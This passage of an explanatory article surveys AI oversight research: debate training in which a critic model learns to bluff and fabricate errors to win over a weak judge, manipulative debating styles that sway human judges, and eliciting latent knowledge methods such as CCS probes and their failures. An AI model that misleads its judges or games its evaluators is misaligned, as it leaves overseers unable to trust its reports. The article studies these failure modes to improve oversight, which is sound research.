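Rewards could override bad instructions as well as good ones. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After enough training she ignored the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. But when the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept making up errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that follows a bad instruction may be easier to correct than one that has learned bad behavior.

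The researchers also froze Alice and trained Bob, the critic, with rewards that depended on the truth. He quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the true answers were his training signal, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This bears on the truth advantage because Bob could learn which solutions were wrong and still struggle to get a weaker judge to accept the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, but the researchers don't know which.

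### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Both teams saw critics exaggerate and mislead, but they describe it differently. Wells's team treats this as a flaw in the game's rules, which reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, give it nothing for being honest, and let it have the last word. The team suggests penalizing critics when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. It doesn't know whether these changes would lead to a sound protocol or only to subtler tricks.

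In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that a lying critic can be part of a working protocol. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. Bob's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible. The researchers compare him to a lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. A solution that survives even unfair attacks has to be very convincing.

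The two positions are closer than this suggests. Wells's team accepts that someone who cares only about the solutions might tolerate dishonest critiques. Kenton and colleagues admit that Bob's bold type and capital letters don't inspire confidence and look like judge hacking, which they want to reduce. The word limit that restrains Bob could also let subtle mistakes through.

The harm from Bob's lies depends partly on which solutions they defeat. If the lies work equally well against all solutions, they add noise and slow Alice's learning. But they may work best against correct solutions that are unfamiliar or hard to explain. Alice would then learn to give answers that are easy to defend, some of which will be wrong. Competition problems are poorly suited to testing for this effect because they have short, definite answers.

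Alice and Bob are the same model, so even if developers delete Bob's critiques, every debate he won by bluffing has already changed the model they are about to release. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model that gets away with cheating in training may become more willing to cheat elsewhere. The same concern should apply to the half of the training that rewards Bob. Developers could train Alice and Bob as separate models, but this would take twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of whether debate training makes models more or less deceptive in general to later work.

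Irving and colleagues hoped that if both debaters could choose their sides, honesty would be the winning strategy for each of them, not just for the one who answers first. In the 2026 experiments, only Alice can choose her side. When her solution is correct, Bob can earn more only by misleading the judge.

The teams had practical reasons for these unequal roles. When Wells's team let both debaters propose solutions, the debaters often proposed essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. Requiring one debater to object keeps the debate going, but that debater can't win honestly when the solution has no flaws.

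These results seem to weaken the original worry that training would cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues had Alice face earlier and later versions of Bob, and Bob face earlier and later versions of Alice. Both players improved at first and then roughly leveled off, with no clear cycling. Training settled down, at least on these problems, though Bob often bluffed while Alice mostly solved them.

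### From judging debates to writing the rules

No person judged a debate in either experiment, partly because people are too slow. A run by Wells's team contained about 51,000 debates, and judging them at ten minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The 2018 proposal dealt with this by having people judge some debates and training a reward model to predict their verdicts. Developers would check the reward model by having it and people judge the same debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept part of that plan by training their judge on human verdicts from earlier debates.

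The 2026 judges were ordinary language models following written instructions. Kenton and colleagues expect this to become normal, with each generation of AI judging the next, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would "design the rules governing the debate", audit the results and improve the protocol. This changes the human role from 2018, when every reward was a human judgment or a prediction of one. People now decide what the judge should look for, but nobody trains it to reach the verdict a person would.

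Using human judges again wouldn't by itself prevent judge hacking. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. Only the debaters knew the story, and the rules forbade them to invent facts. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style. It padded its argument, used needless jargon, slipped in logical fallacies or tried to fix an early impression in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points), whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show which of the styles worked.

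Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one language model, so the figure describes manipulation that had already worked on a model. But they produced that manipulation with instructions alone, whereas a debater in training would have thousands of chances to learn what works on its judge.

People could perhaps rule only on the cases they feel sure about. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61.3 percent of all human verdicts after a debate were correct. Among verdicts given with confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75 percent were correct, though only 27.6 percent of verdicts were that confident. Relying on confidence is also risky, because people in the same experiment who talked to a single adviser became surer without becoming more accurate.

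People who now write the rules face a similar difficulty when they don't know the true answers. With the word limit, for example, the researchers saw a failure, worked out its cause and changed the protocol. Anyone could notice that Bob was winning nearly every debate, but the researchers needed the true answers to see that Alice's accuracy was collapsing. If Bob's hacking had been less lopsided, an auditor without those answers might have missed it. For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth, which would help only as far as people can trust that model.

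### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator puts a probability on each part of the prover's argument. In *When Debate Fails*, they report that the method "consistently fails to elicit truthful or robust reasoning". They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn.

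Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They debated whether a proposed answer to a QuALITY question was correct. At the end of each debate, larger commercial models voted on whether the last subclaim was true. The researchers trained the estimator to minimize its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. For example, if it gives a true claim a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.09. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

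Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Larger versions, with three and eight billion parameters, did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50 percent.

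According to the theorem, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly if certain conditions hold. A failed experiment counts against the theorem only if those conditions held.

| What the theorem assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Human judgment correctly settles the last subclaim | Language models voted, and the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |
| The prover can split the question into subclaims that it can answer | The subclaims were often incoherent or off the point |
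| The argument is stable, not fragile | Without coherent subclaims, there was hardly an argument whose stability anyone could assess |
| The players reach an equilibrium, in which the prover does as well as it can given how the estimator will respond | The prover barely changed during training |

None of the conditions clearly held, so the result is no evidence against the theorem. Guan and Hou agree that they haven't refuted the framework, but they claim to have found a gap between an equilibrium that exists and one that training can reach. Such a gap can exist in principle, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. But their experiment provides little evidence about it. They tracked the prover's distance from the original model, which stayed almost flat. The prover had hardly changed, so it had failed to learn rather than settled on a bad strategy or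 been drawn away from a good one.

That may have an ordinary explanation, such as a model that was too small, rewards that were too noisy or training that was too short. Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and not a result of scale, but they list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Their experiments don't settle the matter, because their largest debater was Llama 3.1 8B, which Wells's team had picked as a weak judge, and it trained for only 120 rounds over four days. They also describe two simpler methods for comparison, direct answering and conventional debate, but report no results for either. If those had failed in the same setup, the training itself would probably be the cause.

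The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol is meant to solve. The debates were too short to hide a flaw in, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models had tried. They did find that small models struggle to split a claim sensibly and to assign a probability to each piece, and any real test will require both skills. Guan and Hou propose to work on these skills separately. They would first make sure that the final votes are reliable and train the estimator on subclaims with known answers. Then they would hold the estimator fixed while the prover learns, and train the two together only once that works.

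## How researchers judged whether an experiment tested the original idea

Guan and Hou's failed training run revealed little about prover-estimator debate, because none of the theorem's conditions clearly held. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems may mostly measure reading, so a child who fails it could still be good at mathematics. A debate experiment can similarly make the proposal look better or worse than it is. Researchers have used quite different rules for deciding when a result counts as a test of the original idea.

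### What would have counted against factored cognition?

Ought picked tasks on which a success would have supported a safety case, and its defenders said that failures on them didn't refute anything. This is a sensible way to look for an existence proof. If one team had solved the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of its members had read, that would have shown that splitting up a problem can work, even if many other teams had failed. But a research program also needs some possible result that would make its supporters less confident.

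Amplification needs deeper trees to do better than shallow ones, so Ought could have tested it by predicting that accuracy would rise as trees grew from one level to four. If accuracy had stayed flat under several sensible ways of splitting the work, that would have been evidence against the idea, and the test would not have required a tree of 29,524 people. The film-review experiment was the beginning of such a test, but it added only one level.

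A simple experiment can fairly test a necessary condition of a proposal even if it looks nothing like the finished system. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Jan Leike said the first question about recursive reward modeling was whether reward modeling worked without recursion, because if it didn't, nobody could hope to build a whole hierarchy out of it. A failure would therefore count heavily against the proposal, while a success would remove only one obstacle. He added that researchers could also study how well an agent learns from slightly wrong labels without building the hierarchy.

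Leike had himself moved from theory to experiments. His doctoral work was about AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run. By the time he finished, deep reinforcement learning was working well in practice, even though theorists could construct a two-state problem on which a much simpler learning method failed completely. Such a counterexample proves that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't predict how a real system will behave.

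### A standard set in advance

Paul Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center, wanted methods that no such counterexample could defeat. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search program chooses the actions whose predicted video people like best. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The model must represent the tampering somehow to predict the misleading video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it.

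The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions using the model's own computations. People would train it on videos simple enough for them to judge with confidence, then hope that it also answers honestly about the others. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** works out what the model itself has concluded about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
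- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

If the video shows a thief carrying off the diamond, the direct translator and the human simulator both say that it is gone. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those cases. If the people who label the videos make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator, because it copies their mistakes.

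Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce a bad reporter. If a model could work that way, they write, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". The breaker must also show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

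They chose this rule because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterward, with little warning. It also lets them reject an idea after an afternoon's discussion instead of waiting for an experiment. But they may also reject methods that would work on every system anyone ever builds. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited the public to play the builder, says that the situations in which a method fails "may or may not come up in practice".

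### Why successful debate might not be enough

The builder suggests having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what happened and can label the video correctly. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong answer in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more careful person, who checks all 100. This reporter answers correctly in training but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

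The next idea is to use AI assistants to improve people's understanding. Christiano and colleagues assume that one of the 2018 proposals (debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling) works as well as anyone could hope, so that the assistants are honest and can speed up science. The breaker replies that gradient descent may still learn some things with less compute than any process people can follow. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less compute than training one that can also explain why. With a similar amount of compute, the assistants would then never teach people everything the vault's model has learned, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human could still miss the tampering.

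Christiano helped write both the amplification and debate papers, but by 2021 he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked. By this standard, even successful experiments on debate or amplification could not have settled the matter. The argument depends on competitiveness, because this counterexample would be much less convincing if developers were willing to spend much more on the assistants than on the model they supervise.

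### Looking for truth inside a model

A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment on a similar problem. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), ignores a model's output and uses its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

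1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from one and the average for all the "No" versions from the other, so that the last word doesn't give the answer away.
3. Train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true.

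The probe never sees a correct answer. Training minimizes this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second keeps the probe from always answering 50 percent. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two answers of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, and a consistent, fully confident pair, such as 1 and 0, would give a loss of 0.

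Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the true answers gave 83.7 percent. CCS closed about 24 percent of the gap between those two methods. Putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. This suggested that CCS could find information in a model that its answers didn't reflect.

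Training a CCS probe doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This weakens the claim that CCS used no labels, because measuring accuracy requires them. It also means that no probe can score below 50 percent. Burns and colleagues describe a way to make the choice without labels but didn't use it in these evaluations.

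### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Its probabilities would always be consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero.

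The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a probe this simple can represent them, so the team also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half of their movie review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Probes that had recognized whether a review was positive now did no better than chance, and many CCS probes identified the added word every time. When the prompt instead mentioned what somebody called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

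Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the result of a subtler test is more worrying. The model saw examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and, because she disliked capitalism, always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies. It then saw a new text without Alice's answer. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer, as Alice would have, when the new text was about a company, but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the better ones only in their random starting values.

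Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe which seems to report Alice's opinion of a review might only be checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Their main conclusion holds either way. They also found that CCS mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, so CCS's successes may have had little to do with consistency, the property of truth that motivated it.

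### What its author thought CCS had shown

Burns had claimed less for the method than some of its admirers did. In a post about the paper, he wrote that the paper did not show whether anyone could separate what a model believes from what a human would say, which is the central distinction in ELK. He was happy to give up the worst-case rule and rely on regularities that real networks happen to have. He also had reason to expect the results to carry over to stronger models, because the method never uses human judgment and so has no obvious point at which that judgment becomes too weak for it.

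He thought that a superhuman model would have only a few features resembling truth, and that researchers could tell them apart. On questions too hard for people, the "what a human would say" feature should indicate uncertainty, while the feature for the model's own belief should indicate confidence. One reader objected that people are often confident when they are wrong, especially if they think they have all the relevant information. Someone watching a skillfully faked video of a diamond is in that position. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the features would be few, since representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

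Another commenter thought the use of labels was a side issue. If a model represents truth very simply, ordinary training with some labels should find that representation too, and if it doesn't, neither approach is likely to work. The commenter thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would remain the simpler strategy for some time after models passed human level, and valued CCS as an early test of that. A third commenter warned that a solution that relied on accidental regularities might fail once developers trained a model against it, as happened to the judges in the debate experiments.

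The DeepMind team was more than 95 percent confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and about 70 percent confident that the wider family of consistency-based methods would not either. The team had tried to use CCS to detect deception before writing its criticism.

### Harder datasets and an impossibility proof

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns and Leike, describes a chat assistant trained without human labels that did better than a similar assistant trained with them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then argued that the usual test datasets are too convenient, because truth is their most noticeable feature, about half the answers are true, and every question has an answer.

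They removed these conveniences one at a time, and no method coped reliably:

- **Something more noticeable than truth.** When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually cost less than five. When asked whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
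- **Lopsided data.** The task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after seeing almost only safe ones. The researchers measured how often a method ranks a safe example above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. Only one method got above 0.75. It had learned from labeled examples of an easier task, and it reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.
- **Questions without answers.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

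However, CCS did as well as before, or better, when every mathematics solution in its training data was wrong, which surprised the researchers. Canavan and colleagues could measure these effects only because they had the correct answers. In the situations where people want to use these methods, a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, returned to theory and gave ELK a formal definition. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. An AI that sincerely but wrongly believes the diamond is safe can say so honestly. They prove two results about an AI that performs as well as possible on its training objective:

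- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, the AI will simulate the evaluator and so will not be honest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the AI may still turn out to be a simulator.

The evaluator can have help, so the same reasoning would apply to a judge who has just heard a debate. Better judgments in training mean that failure is no longer certain, but they don't guarantee success. The second result shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is, and it covers training methods that treat all equally capable AIs alike. It might not apply to a method that examines the model's internals or happens to favor honest answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) looks for a tendency to favor honest answers by telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, in the hope that the model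 will generalize to an ideal evaluator that was not part of its training.

### Conferences, prizes and research agendas

The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the CCS paper by Burns and colleagues as a poster in 2023. In 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave a best-paper award to Khan and colleagues' paper on an experiment in which debaters quoted from a story the judge couldn't see. We can't infer much about the safety claims from either decision. A paper can be original, careful and correct about the accuracy of a judge or a probe while leaving open whether the result extends to superhuman AI, and an award doesn't rate these qualities separately.

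Some of the most searching questions came from public comments. One researcher, who spent about eight hours reviewing the CCS paper for an online forum, praised it for trying something simple that many people expected to fail, but objected to using test answers to choose which end of the scale meant "true". Another reader of the DeepMind experiments pointed out that a probe that detected only the word "Banana" would give the "Yes" and "No" versions the same probability, so it should have had a high loss. The team explained that the probe had learned a combination of the added word and the "Yes" or "No", and that the subtraction step doesn't remove this combination.

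The ELK prizes judged proposals by the theorists' own standard, which was whether they survived a search for counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the video, while the truth can differ between two identical videos. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider compatible with the video, and then describes that situation. Its answers are hard to predict but unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

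People who plan research tend to ask which parts of a safety argument still lack support. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda and the debate safety case, for example, both list unsolved problems. *Comprehension Audits* applies a blunter test, which is whether any leading company uses such a method in production. A method that works could still fail this test because it is expensive or inconvenient.

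| Standard | What passing it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success would support a safety case | The approach can work at least once | Evidence against the idea, because failures don't count |
| No plausible counterexample | Nobody has thought of a way for it to fail | Methods that would work on every system people actually build |
| Publication or an award | Experts consider the work good | Whether the result applies to the original problem |
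| Gaps in a safety argument | Which assumption an experiment supports | Assumptions that nobody has written down |

### Does a higher score mean better oversight?

Most of these experiments count correct answers, and more capable models give more of them. In the CCS paper, one model was right 80.4 percent of the time when asked directly, and its probe was right 82.1 percent of the time. A weaker model was right 56.0 percent of the time, and its probe 61.7 percent. If the next model's probe reached 90 percent, researchers could not tell from that score whether the method had become better at finding knowledge or the model had more of it. Any safety benchmark whose scores rise with general capability has this problem, and a developer could use it to present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

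Such benchmarks can still be useful. Some connection with capability is unavoidable, because no method can elicit knowledge that a model lacks. Researchers can also hold capability fixed by testing the same model with and without the method, as most debate experiments do with their judges. But that comparison shows only that the method raised the score. Anthropic's automated researchers also raised their score, but one of their best methods made a model worse at code.

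The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people know the truth, so questions with known answers can't be used to tell them apart. *MechELK* (2026) measures its success partly by how often the answer it elicits is correct. It puts some of its questions to models that researchers deliberately trained to answer wrongly while retaining the right answer internally. This is a good way to distinguish what a model says from what it knows, but it doesn't distinguish what the model knows from what people believe, because people wrote the answer key.

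The simplified experiments are useful here because the researchers know the right answer, while a judge who hasn't read the story will often believe the tempting wrong one. If the researchers train a model on that judge's verdicts, they can see whether it learns the truth or the judge's mistake. Nobody could check this with a question that is too hard for everyone. A model could still pass the test by predicting what somebody who had read the story would say, which is the same loophole the breaker found when a person operated the vault.
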